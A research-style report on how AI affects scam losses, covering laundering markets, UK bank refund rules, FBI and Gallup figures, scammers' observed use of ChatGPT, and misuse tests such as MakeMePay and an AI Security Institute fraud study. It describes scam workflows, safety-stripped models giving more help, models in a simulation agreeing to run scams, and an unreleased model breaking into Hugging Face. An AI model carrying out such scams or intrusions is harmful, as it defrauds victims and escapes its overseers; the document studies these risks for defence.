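Closing the markets has mostly moved the business elsewhere. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary, says Huione Guarantee handled at least $31 billion before Telegram banned its channels in May 2025. Huione encouraged its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, which handled $14.6 billion before closing in early 2026. A third market, Xinbi, now handles $35 million a day. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* found that Xinbi's inflows nearly doubled, to $8.9 billion, while its two rivals collapsed.

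Cryptocurrency isn't completely safe for criminals either. *Cracking Southeast Asia's Scam Economy* (Loughlin, 2025) describes an American and British operation against Cambodia's Prince Group in which investigators seized 127,000 bitcoins, worth about $14 billion. Such a seizure can hurt a criminal group badly, but it comes long after the victims have paid.

Gangs also still need bank accounts. In one American case described by the New York Times, a launderer's network registered 74 shell companies to move nearly $80 million, an average of about $1.1 million per company. Victims paid into the companies' bank accounts, and the money was converted to cryptocurrency only later.

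Cryptocurrency and laundering markets have therefore eased, but not removed, the limit on how much scammers can collect. A laundering fee of 15% suggests that gangs that target Americans don't face a severe shortage of money mules.

### Making banks pay

To make it harder for scammers to collect money, the UK has required banks since October 2024 to refund most customers tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Before the rule, a bank lost little by letting money mules hold accounts with it.

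Refunding a victim doesn't take money from the scammer. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks refunded 88% of eligible losses in the first 18 months of the reimbursement rules, but most of that was the banks' own money. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. If the rules reduce what scammers earn, they must do it mainly by getting banks to stop payments.

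Frontier Economics found that monthly losses were about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The firms with the worst records improved most. Among the five that had received the most scam money relative to their size, the rate fell by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, it fell by at most 23%, and at some it didn't fall at all.

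This pattern suggests that the rules worked, because the worst firms had the most to lose from them. But firms with unusually high rates in one year often have lower rates later anyway, and some of these firms might have improved their weak controls without the rules. The rules also applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

By contrast, UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded a 19% rise in these losses in 2025, to £576.4 million, as Seers reported for Reuters. In its response to the evaluation, UK Finance (2026) explained that it counts a loss when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of the claims closed in 2025 involved payments made before the rules began. Because of this delay, the evaluation can't yet show what happened to investment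 scams, and the real fall in losses could be smaller or larger than 21%.

Some scammers may also have switched to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rules caused all of that rise, it would offset more than half of the £73 million. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the rules. The 21% figure also includes many of these payments.

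There is less evidence about individual measures. Many banks now hold suspicious payments for longer, and Confirmation of Payee warns customers when the name they enter doesn't match the account. One firm introduced payment holds, clearer name warnings and better monitoring together, and lost about half as much as it had forecast. But the evaluation doesn't measure the effect of delays or name checks separately, so it's unclear which measure helped, and the forecast may have been wrong.

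Bank staff can also interrupt a scam in person. Under a scheme described in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), they call the police when a customer seems to be paying a scammer. In one case, two customers who had paid £16,000 for work on their gutters came back to withdraw another £15,000 while the two roofers waited outside in a van. The police arrested the roofers. UK Finance says the scheme stopped £58.8 million of payments in 2025, about a tenth of what victims lost to transfer scams that year.

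In the same report, losses from scams that impersonate executives and from those that impersonate banks or the police both fell to record lows in 2025, in data going back to 2020, even though voice cloning became much better and cheaper over those years. UK Finance credits the banks' investment in prevention and greater public awareness. If that is right, stronger checks on payments outweighed any advantage scammers gained from better fakes. Losses reached record highs for purchase, investment and romance scams, in which victims usually don't think they are dealing with anyone they know.

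### Fooling the bank instead of the victim

Realistic impersonation may matter more when the scammer uses it on a bank. People who open an account online often have to photograph an identity document and their own face. A scammer who can fake both can open an account to receive victims' money without recruiting a money mule.

Amerhauser and Thill report that criminal groups use stolen identities and, more recently, deepfakes to get past these checks. An analyst at Chainalysis told the New York Times that AI had made fake identities easier to create. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin also say criminals use deepfakes to open accounts, though both companies sell fraud-detection products. None of them says how many accounts criminals have opened this way, and there appears to be no official figure. BioCatch found that reported mule activity at nine UK institutions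 rose by 16% in 2025, but that figure includes accounts opened by real people.

There is good reason to expect fidelity to matter here. An automated check has no emotions to exploit, so a scammer can't make up for a poor fake with a good story or by trying again on a bad day. One success can also be very lucrative, because many victims can pay into the same account. Each shell company in the American case moved about $1.1 million, and 15% of that is about $160,000. The New York Times doesn't say that anyone used deepfakes to open those accounts, and a personal account would probably handle much less. Still, a launderer could afford to spend far more on a fake that opens an account than the mass scammer could on convincing one victim.

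However, scammers gain little from a perfect fake if real people will lend their accounts for little money. Recruiting these mules is much like running a job scam, so AI could increase their supply by writing the ads and answering applicants, without forging anything. Banks can also catch a mule after the account opens. The British firms that reduced the scam payments coming into their accounts mostly reported better monitoring of accounts and transactions, which can expose a mule account even if the applicant's face was convincing.

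Conversational skill also matters at this stage. British banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often have to talk to a customer directly to stop them believing the scammer. The scammer has to be persuasive enough for the victim to ignore the bank's staff, which may be one reason gangs leave the final push for money to senior workers.

A convincing scam also gives the scammer more time. Victims who still believe in an investment don't ask for a recall or report the account that received their money, and they may keep paying. UK Finance says romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them didn't know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates its warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

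## How much of the recorded loss involves AI?

The experiments, leaks and interviews described so far show what AI can do for a scammer, but not how much money people lose because of it. Recent attempts to count AI-related scams put their share at 2% to 12%, depending on whether they count complaints, dollars or scams.

### What the FBI and Gallup counted

People sent 1,008,597 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2025 and reported losses of $20.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) marks 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%) as related to AI. The people who filed these reported losing $893 million, or 4.3% of the total.

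| Type of crime | Reported losses | Losses marked as AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Job offers | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
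| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Only 1% of losses from business email compromise are labeled as involving AI, even though the category includes fake-executive payment requests, where a cloned voice should be especially useful. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" calls, in which a relative seems to be in trouble, about a fifth of what Arup lost in a single fraud.

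Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, perhaps partly because the FBI's label covers any complaint "reporting AI-related information". That could include a fake investment that only claimed to use AI, like the "Quantum AI" product that affiliates advertised for the Sapphire call centres.

Most victims never complain to the FBI, so Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) is a useful check on the FBI's figures. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in early 2026, and about 6% said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025, which implies roughly 15 million victims. Gallup estimates that they lost $68 billion. A few very large losses strongly affect that estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be from $33 billion to $114 billion.

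Gallup also asked about 472 scams in detail, including some that had happened to another member of the respondent's household. In 12% of them, the respondent said the scammer had used AI or a deepfake. With a sample of this size, the true share could be roughly 9% to 15%.

The 12% is a share of scams, not of money, so AI scams may not have cost 12% of the $68 billion, or about $8 billion. Ash reports in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* that 56% of the scams cost the victim $500 or less. AI's share of the money would be far below 12% if it appeared mostly in those small scams, and could be far higher if it appeared mostly in investment fraud.

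beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) describes a larger estimate from the Consumer Federation of America, which puts total losses for 2025 at $148 billion and losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The federation started from the FBI's data, and its figures for all losses, for cryptocurrency and for AI are each about 7.1 times the FBI's, so it seems to have scaled them all up by the same factor. If so, the $6.3 billion figure adds no information about AI beyond what the FBI's data already contained.

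The American agencies' totals cannot be added together either, because some victims complain to both the Federal Trade Commission and the FBI, and the commission also receives reports from other agencies. AARP gives the commission's figure for investment scams as $7.9 billion, close to the FBI's $8.6 billion.

### Why these shares don't measure AI's effect

Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. A person who gets a fluent message from a stranger doesn't know whether the stranger wrote it, pasted it from a script or had ChatGPT translate it from Chinese. AI use of this kind goes uncounted unless the victim finds out about it.

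The FBI makes a similar point when it compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion. It takes the gap as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That is probably true, but the gap would be the same if most of the other scams hadn't used AI.

Some reports probably also overstate AI's role. A faked video of a celebrity is memorable, so victims may mention it even if a salesman's phone calls did most to persuade them. People also mistake real material for AI, as listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study did with many of the human recordings.

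The hardest problem is that a scam that used AI might have worked without it. A parent who pays after hearing a cloned voice might also have paid after a "Hi Mum" text. To see how much this matters, suppose that AI drafted or translated the messages behind 70% of the losses the FBI didn't mark as involving AI, and that nobody noticed. The 70% is hypothetical but plausible, since every compound insider interviewed about AI from late 2024 used ChatGPT daily.

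| What to count | Losses | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Losses the FBI marked | $0.9 billion | 4% |
| Those, plus losses where AI worked on the messages unnoticed | $14.9 billion | 71% |
| Extra losses, if scammers would have taken 90% of the $14.9 billion without AI | $1.5 billion | 7% |
| Extra losses, if they would have taken half of it without AI | $7.4 billion | 36% |

The share of losses involving AI rises from 4% to 71% even though victims lose the same amount. AI could also have added no losses, if gangs used it only to do the same work with fewer people. Complaints and surveys can help with the first two rows of the table, but the last two depend on what would have happened without AI, which victims can't report.

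### Losses before and after ChatGPT

Another approach is to ignore the labels and check whether total losses grew faster after capable models became common. The FBI's totals go back far enough for this comparison.

| Period | Losses at the start | Losses at the end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | about $1 billion | $4.2 billion | about 30% |
| 2020 to 2022 | $4.2 billion | $10.3 billion | 57% |
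| 2022 to 2025 | $10.3 billion | $20.9 billion | 27% |

The fastest growth in losses came before ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, and AI isn't needed to explain the totals. It could still have had a large effect, because growth might have slowed much more without it, and cheap, reliable voice agents arrived only towards the end of the period.

Several other things could have raised losses. People spent more time online during the pandemic, and more of them may have learned where to complain. But more reporting alone can't explain the increase, because the number of complaints rose by only 27% between 2020 and 2025, while the average loss per complaint almost quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700.

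Cryptocurrency is a better candidate, because it lets victims quickly send large payments that no bank can reverse. Complaints involving it accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of all losses. Of this, $7.2 billion was investment fraud, which the FBI blames largely on scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The growth of these compounds would have raised losses even without language models.

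Between 2024 and 2025, complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% but losses rose by only 25%, so the average loss per complaint fell by about 16%. If the complaints reflect actual fraud, gangs stole from more people but took less from each on average. That pattern fits wider reach better than more persuasive scams, although people with smaller losses may instead have become more willing to report them.

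Press accounts often skip these alternatives. *AI-powered scams drove surge in fraud attempts during 2025* (Çelebi, 2026) credits AI in its title for a rise in fraud attempts. The article describes a survey of 10,000 people by the security company F-Secure, in which the number who lost money to scams more than doubled in a year. Even if that increase is real, a count of victims can't show what caused it.

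Trends in other countries also make AI look less decisive. Scammers everywhere can get much the same models, yet scam cases have fallen in Singapore. British losses from scams that impersonate executives, banks or the police have also fallen. AI may still have added to these losses, but banks, platforms and police evidently had a larger effect.

### What scammers are seen to use AI for

AI companies can see uses of their models that victims can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, probably run from Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. The gang bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

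On Telegram, automated software and human workers using ChatGPT both handled the conversation. A "mentor" then pushed the man to pay for a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last. In daily reports, also written with ChatGPT, the gang listed how much it hoped to take from each target in a final payment. The scheme resembles the earlier example in which software screens targets for human closers.

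OpenAI estimates that the gang was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but this estimate rests mainly on what the scammers typed. Despite the automation, OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a key reason people engaged. It also judges that how a scam distributes its messages significantly affects its success, however much AI the scammers use.

A second gang posed as law firms that could recover money people had already lost to fraud. It mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer. It also made a fake New York bar association card and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere.

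OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian border city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. Its members generated images of passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations. They also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions.

The table sorts these uses, and some from studies of criminal forums, by their main benefit to the scammer. Labour saving includes less follow-up and office work.

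| Use of AI | Main effect | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Translating chats with targets | Labour saving | Realism and reach |
| Chatbot that answers the first replies | Labour saving | None obvious |
| Staff records, accounts and daily reports | Labour saving | None obvious |
| Text for ads, posts and fake profiles | Realism | Labour saving |
| Forged cards, passports and legal notices | Realism | Labour saving |
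| Cloned voices and faked video calls | Realism | None obvious |
| Web pages and bot accounts in bulk | Reach | Labour saving |

Labour saving appears in six of the seven rows, but the list doesn't show which uses bring in the most money. One forged document might persuade a victim to send $50,000, while keeping tidy staff records for a year might save the gang a few hundred dollars. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another Cambodian scam network that wanted AI to make its existing work "more efficient and error-free", which includes both labour saving and polish.

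### What criminals tell each other

Criminals also discuss AI on forums that anyone can join. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms, and read 3,203 of them closely. They later added threads up to July 2026. They found plenty of interest but patchy adoption, mostly in schemes that already earned very little per attempt and so had to run in bulk. Forum members were filling websites with AI-generated articles to earn advertising money, selling AI-generated e-books and running social media bots.

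Romance scams were one of the few kinds of fraud where members described using AI successfully. One man said he answered messages in a cloned voice, which helped people trust him. He sent a photo with the person's name in it only if they wanted more proof, and in rare cases he made a deepfaked video call. Posts about faked voices and video in corporate fraud mostly repeated news stories.

Some members who sold sexual chats under false identities complained that automation was hurting sales, because customers had grown wary of chatbots and some now went to AI companions instead. One member advised another, who worked with a real woman, to advertise this and charge more. If this is common, automated chats may lower the conversion rate even for scammers who don't use them.

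From January 2026, many more members used AI to write ordinary software. A typical post announced a finished project and complained that it wasn't making money. These members could now produce software easily, but finding paying customers was still hard.

Fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark web forum, also rarely mention AI. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments from nine of these communities for AI terms. They found 1,102 (0.30%) that mentioned AI, 682 of them in the hacking community.

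The communities about exploiting banks and laundering money had eight mentions between them, compared with about 52 expected at the average rate for the whole collection. The first mention in the bank community came in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the laundering community came in February 2025. This fits the earlier evidence that cash-out depends mostly on accounts, mules and brokers.

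Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, but even in the hacking community, AI came up in only about 1% of posts and comments. Mentions are also a poor measure of use, because someone who pastes a victim's message into ChatGPT every day has no particular reason to post about it.

Forums also attract hobbyists and small operators more than large gangs, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if AI had transformed cybercrime, a market for specialised tools would have appeared on the forums. But C4ADS found vendors using their own websites to sell AI translation and automatic replies to scammers, so that market may exist outside the forums. The forum studies are good evidence that AI hasn't made fraud easy for beginners, but they provide much less evidence about the compounds, which probably take far more money.

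### Do scams that use AI earn more?

INTERPOL estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud, but a comparison between scammers who use AI and scammers who don't could produce that figure even if AI had no effect on their income.

Suppose there are 100 fraud gangs. Twenty are large and make $5 million a year each, and 80 are small and make $500,000 each, whether or not they use AI. Large gangs have technical staff and money for software, so 18 of the 20 use AI, compared with 16 of the 80 small ones. The 34 gangs that use AI make an average of about $2.9 million a year, and the other 66 average about $640,000. The AI users make about 4.5 times as much only because large gangs are more likely to use AI.

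Fraud gangs may well gain from AI, and the gain could be large. To measure it, researchers would have to follow the same gangs before and after they started using AI, or compare gangs that use AI with gangs of similar size that run similar scams without it.

In the FBI's figures, the average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,700 average for all complaints. The comparison is rough because investment fraud, one of the most expensive types, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints.

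The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers $799 million of the AI-related losses. If each of those complaints had involved the average loss for its type, the total would have been about $667 million. AI-related complaints therefore cost about 20% more than similar complaints, instead of nearly twice as much.

| Type of crime | Average loss, AI-related complaints | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
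| Investment fraud | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Tech support | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance | $30,400 | $40,100 |

In romance and tech support scams, victims who reported AI lost less than average. These figures may leave out the scams in which AI worked best, so AI probably didn't make the scams less effective. Someone who notices a lover's face flicker on a video call may stop paying, while a victim who never notices keeps sending money and later files a complaint that doesn't mention AI.

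## Do misuse tests measure what drives losses?

Loss figures come after the harm and can't show how much of it a model caused, so AI companies and governments also test the models themselves, often before release. Ideally, a misuse evaluation would measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with a model than without it. Most fraud tests measure something easier, such as whether the model refuses to help or how good its answers are.

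The reasoning behind this goes back at least to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It listed spam and phishing among the abuses that a shortage of good writers can limit, and concluded that the potential for misuse "increases as the quality of text synthesis improves". If writing no longer limits scammers, we may learn little about losses from testing how well a model writes.

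### What the tests score

| Kind of test | What it scores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | How often the model avoids giving forbidden help | Harmful uses of innocent-looking requests |
| Quality of material | How usable a draft, plan or tool is | Whether anyone would reply or pay |
| Persuasion | How often a model or a person gives money away | What it costs to find and talk to targets |
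| Help relative to web search | What the model adds to information a criminal could find anyway | Labour the model saves |

OpenAI's MakeMePay tests persuasion by having one model play a con artist and another play the "mark", who has $100. *Make Me Pay* describes a version for Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software. By default, this version runs 20 conversations of up to 15 turns each and records how often the mark donates and how much.

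The tester also chooses the mark's personality. The "balanced" mark is careful with money. The "guarded" mark knows that the other speaker will try to deceive it and has instructions not to give money away for any reason. The "generous" mark wants to give the money away as soon as possible. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which mark the con artist faced.

Schmalbach's *GPT-4.5* reports that the model got a payment 57% of the time in OpenAI's tests, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. This doesn't mean GPT-4.5 was 57 times as dangerous to the public, because the target was another language model, and Squire's simulated buyers showed how differently models can behave from people. A model that refuses to play the con artist also scores zero, just like one that tries and fails, so a low score may reflect either refusal or poor persuasion.

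Google DeepMind's Money Talks test uses people as the targets. *Gemma 2* (2024), a technical report on a company model that is now more than two years old, says participants could give part of their bonus to charity, and researchers recorded the average amount they agreed to donate. This is closer to fraud than MakeMePay because people give up real money. But giving to charity isn't like losing money to a scammer, and some participants may have been glad to do it. In another test in the report, the model tried to persuade people of wrong answers to questions and did much worse than human persuaders.

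Some fraud benchmarks measure how well a model resists scams, not whether it helps scammers. *Fraud-R1* (2025) presents models with fraudulent messages, emails and posts in English and Chinese. *FraudShield* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes one setting in which the model advises a person who has not yet decided what to do and another in which it plays a role itself. A poor score still matters for losses because a model that misses a scam may give its user bad advice. If people let AI agents spend money for them, those agents could also become viable targets.

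### The AI Security Institute's fraud study

Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. For each crime, they imagined three kinds of criminal: a person with few technical skills, a technically skilled person working alone, and an organised group. Law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios.

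Each test was a conversation of 12 prompts, with two prompts for each of six stages of a crime:

- planning
- gathering information about targets
- faking identities, websites or documents
- contacting and deceiving targets
- avoiding detection
- scaling up to reach more people

The researchers ran 20,088 combinations of prompt, model and settings five times each. GPT-4.1 then graded the responses for actionability and information access, each on a six-point scale. On a sample of responses, its actionability grades matched those of human experts nearly as closely as the experts' grades matched each other. Its information access grades matched about as closely as the experts' did.

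| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model refuses or doesn't answer | Model refuses or doesn't answer |
| 2 | Only general information | No better than a basic web search |
| 3 | Draft that needs more work | Organises information faster than manual research |
| 4 | Material ready to use | Detailed guidance, including how to fix problems |
| 5 | Tool that works with human oversight | New insights and details that are hard to find |
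| 6 | Tool that works with minimal human direction | Predicts future developments |

On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored two or below and 5.6% scored four or above. On information access, the figures were 67.5% and 7.5%. The two models with their safety training removed scored four or above much more often on actionability (22.5%), but only slightly more often on information access (10.7%).

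Mai and colleagues conclude that current text models give fraudsters relatively little help unless the user makes a serious effort to get around the models' safeguards. However, the scores imply that 25% of responses scored exactly three for information access, meaning they organised information faster than a person could by hand. Saving research time can help a scammer because time is one of the main things a scam requires.

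An average over 14 models also understates the risk, since a scammer can pick the most helpful one. With the wording that drew the most help, a small Llama model without its safety training had the highest predicted actionability score, 3.26, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 1.45. Larger or newer models didn't generally score higher.

The study's test gives a very capable model a score of one if it refuses, so it can't show how much the model would help if somebody got it to comply. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary of the study, therefore goes too far in concluding that safety training, rather than capability, determines the risk of misuse.

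According to the summary, almost all the high actionability scores also came from open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) with weakened or missing safeguards. The two models without safety training were among about 30 model configurations, so if each configuration got the same number of tests, those two produced only about a quarter of the high scores.

Other features of the study could make the risk look smaller than it is. The prompts were fixed, whereas a real criminal would read each answer and ask for what was missing. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Mai and colleagues explain that few responses scored five or six because those scores required models to carry out tasks on their own, which they could not do at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that by September 2026 a model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person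 guiding each step.

The comparison with web search could be wrong in either direction, because experts judged what a criminal could have found online and nobody did the searches. The study also covered only text, so it doesn't show how much cloned voices or forged documents help.

The study's scaling stage measures advice about scaling. A model scores well if it explains how to reach more people, for example through several social networks. The stage doesn't test whether the model can hold a thousand conversations at once, or what that would cost. A model could refuse every question about how to run a romance scam and still translate the scammer's messages. The study also doesn't cover cash-out.

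Mai and colleagues tested models mainly as advisers to criminals, while Squire told models to run the scam themselves in a simulation. Squire's finding that most of them did so therefore doesn't contradict the study by Mai and colleagues.

### What companies test before release

OpenAI used to assess persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It stopped in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected.

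OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework now prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Most fraud probably would not meet the last two criteria, because it is an old crime and its losses build up over many cases.

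OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It covers "harmful manipulation", but describes this mainly as influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The same document counts a $1 billion loss from a single incident as severe harm. Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 were about 21 times as large, but they were spread over about a million complaints. Annual fraud losses can therefore be many times that threshold even if no single scam comes close to it.

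OpenAI's way of classifying hacking risk would suit fraud better. Its second tier of cyber risk covers models that help small organisations by removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A similar tier for fraud could cover models that let a small gang talk to far more people.

The system cards OpenAI has recently published with new models mostly test whether a model behaves acceptably when someone asks for help with fraud. The GPT-6 Astra card measures how often the model's responses and actions stay within OpenAI's rules, and reports that Astra behaves more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users ask it to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud.

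OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that model's August update, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.997 out of 1 for "nonviolent illicit behavior", a category that presumably includes fraud. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.934. The test uses conversations that earlier models handled badly and leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, so the score doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It also doesn't measure how much scammers gain from requests that break no rule, such as translating a friendly message.

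OpenAI does not track fraud as a dangerous capability. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the reasons were Astra's hacking ability and an unreleased model's break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

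By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) defines the risk as misuse of a model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, causing "additional expected harm at severe scale". This could cover a model that helps scammers take $1,000 each from a million people. The word "additional" requires a comparison with what would have happened without the model.

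### Cost, barriers to entry and scale

Mai and colleagues cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda's *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) for the argument that capability tests can misjudge risk. The two Cisco researchers argue that a risk depends on what could go wrong, how often it happens and how much damage it does. A capability test identifies what could go wrong but only partly shows how often it happens. Frequency also depends on whether criminals adopt the tool, which they are more likely to do if it cuts costs, lets them attack many people at once, needs little skill or helps them evade defences.

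Their main example is phishing. If the difficulty of writing emails had limited phishing, attacks should have surged after ChatGPT's release, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a company that had given away web domains. This suggests that the supply of cheap domains limited phishing more than the supply of good emails did. But losses can rise without an increase in attacks if each attack becomes more effective.

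Lukošiūtė and Swanda also worry that researchers may study a threat for years because it is technically interesting. More than 7,700 papers on altered images that fool image classifiers cite a 2013 paper. Yet the pair found no documented case of criminals using the main technique to cause harm in a live system. Attackers who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

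Drawing on Herley, "Realism and Reach in AI-Enabled Fraud" suggests that testing whether models can write convincing phishing emails may measure the wrong thing. Perhaps researchers should test whether models can write deliberately suspicious messages that attract only the most likely victims. But this advice is already out of date for many scams, because software can now hold conversations with victims cheaply. The most useful test therefore depends on current prices, which supports the paper's broader recommendation that evaluations include economic measures.

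### The case for testing output quality

Tests of output quality are still worth running, partly because they are cheap. Squire's 1,200 simulated chats cost less than $20 and harmed no one, whereas a proper test of voice clones might need 1,500 people for each version of the voice.

These tests are also easy to repeat. OpenAI says it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs automated tests that can keep up. Its experts run slower "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

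The strongest reason for misuse tests is that they can give early warning. A model that loses track of a conversation can't run a romance scam, however cheap it is to use. If a new model can keep its story straight for weeks, banks and platforms should know before gangs do. Evidence of losses could take years to appear, since many victims don't realise that the scammer used AI, or even that they are being scammed.

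But the warning is useful only while models still score differently. OpenAI introduced harder refusal tests because its models scored almost perfectly on the old ones. Tests of polish have a similar problem. In Braunschweig, a generic GPT-4o email got no more clicks than a competent human template, so we would learn almost nothing about losses from a higher grammar score. Quality tests are more informative for abilities that still vary, such as imitating a familiar voice or calming a suspicious victim.

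### Matching tests to the funnel

The table lists seven capabilities, the stages of the scam funnel they mainly affect, and a test that would show whether each one increases losses.

| Capability | Stage it affects | Evidence that it raises losses | A test that would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | Reply | Weak: no extra clicks over a competent human template | Send the same story in clumsy and fluent versions and count replies and later compliance |
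| Personalisation | Reply | Moderate for clicks, none for payments | Send the same story with and without personal details, then ask for something costlier than a click |
| Impersonation fidelity | Payment and cash-out | A few very large cases, but no controlled test | Keep the script fixed and vary the quality of the clone; try fake faces on bank identity checks |
| Conversational skill | Conversation and payment | Limited: small experiments with harmless requests or made-up secrets | Compare a model with experienced human persuaders when participants have real money to lose |
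| Translation | Contact and conversation | Strong for use by gangs, none for added losses | Compare replies, compliance and staff time in languages the operator does and doesn't speak |
| Parallel operation | Conversation | Strong for lower costs, little for full automation by gangs | Run 10, 1,000 and 100,000 simulated chats and record cost, errors and staff time |
| Target sorting | Conversation and payment | Gangs do it, but nobody has published its accuracy | Have a model rank old chats by who will pay, then check against payment records |

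Tests with real stakes could build on Money Talks by giving participants a bonus and having a partner ask for some of it in return for a false promise. The researchers would give the money back afterwards, but an ethics board would still have to approve the deception. People may also be more careless with a $10 bonus than with their savings.

A test of conversational skill should also continue after the first payment. In a job scam that OpenAI investigated, the scammers used its model to write messages that demanded an "activation fee", pressured people who hesitated, and made excuses to those who seemed to have paid. British romance scam victims make nearly ten payments on average, so a test that stops at the first would miss much of the harm.

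Personalisation is easy to confuse with target selection. OpenAI describes a romance-investment gang that often targeted American men in their 40s who had medical jobs, replying to their posts about golf. Mentioning golf may have helped, but the gang may have gained more by choosing people with high incomes. The test in the table avoids this problem by assigning the personal details at random.

### Added payments per dollar

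These tests would produce click rates, prices and accuracy scores that can't be compared directly. One way to put them in the same unit is to ask how much more money a scammer could collect with the model on the same budget:

added payments per dollar = (payments with the model − payments without it) ÷ scammer's budget

"Payments" here means money that victims send and banks don't block or recover. Suppose a scammer has $21,000 to spend, and that:

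- sending a message costs 1 cent
- 1% of people reply to the ordinary message
- a human conversation costs $20, and one with software costs $0.10
- 2% of those who reply pay $2,000 each
- a more convincing message triples the replies, but only 1% of all those who reply pay
- the scammer can always find more people to contact, and spends his whole budget.

Without AI, each reply costs $21, made up of $1 for 100 messages and $20 for the conversation. The scammer can afford 1,000 conversations, and 20 victims send him $40,000.

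| What the model adds | Conversations | Victims send | Added payments per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | $40,000 | None |
| More convincing message | 1,033 | $21,000 | −$0.92 |
| Human chats that persuade twice as many to pay | 1,000 | $80,000 | $1.90 |
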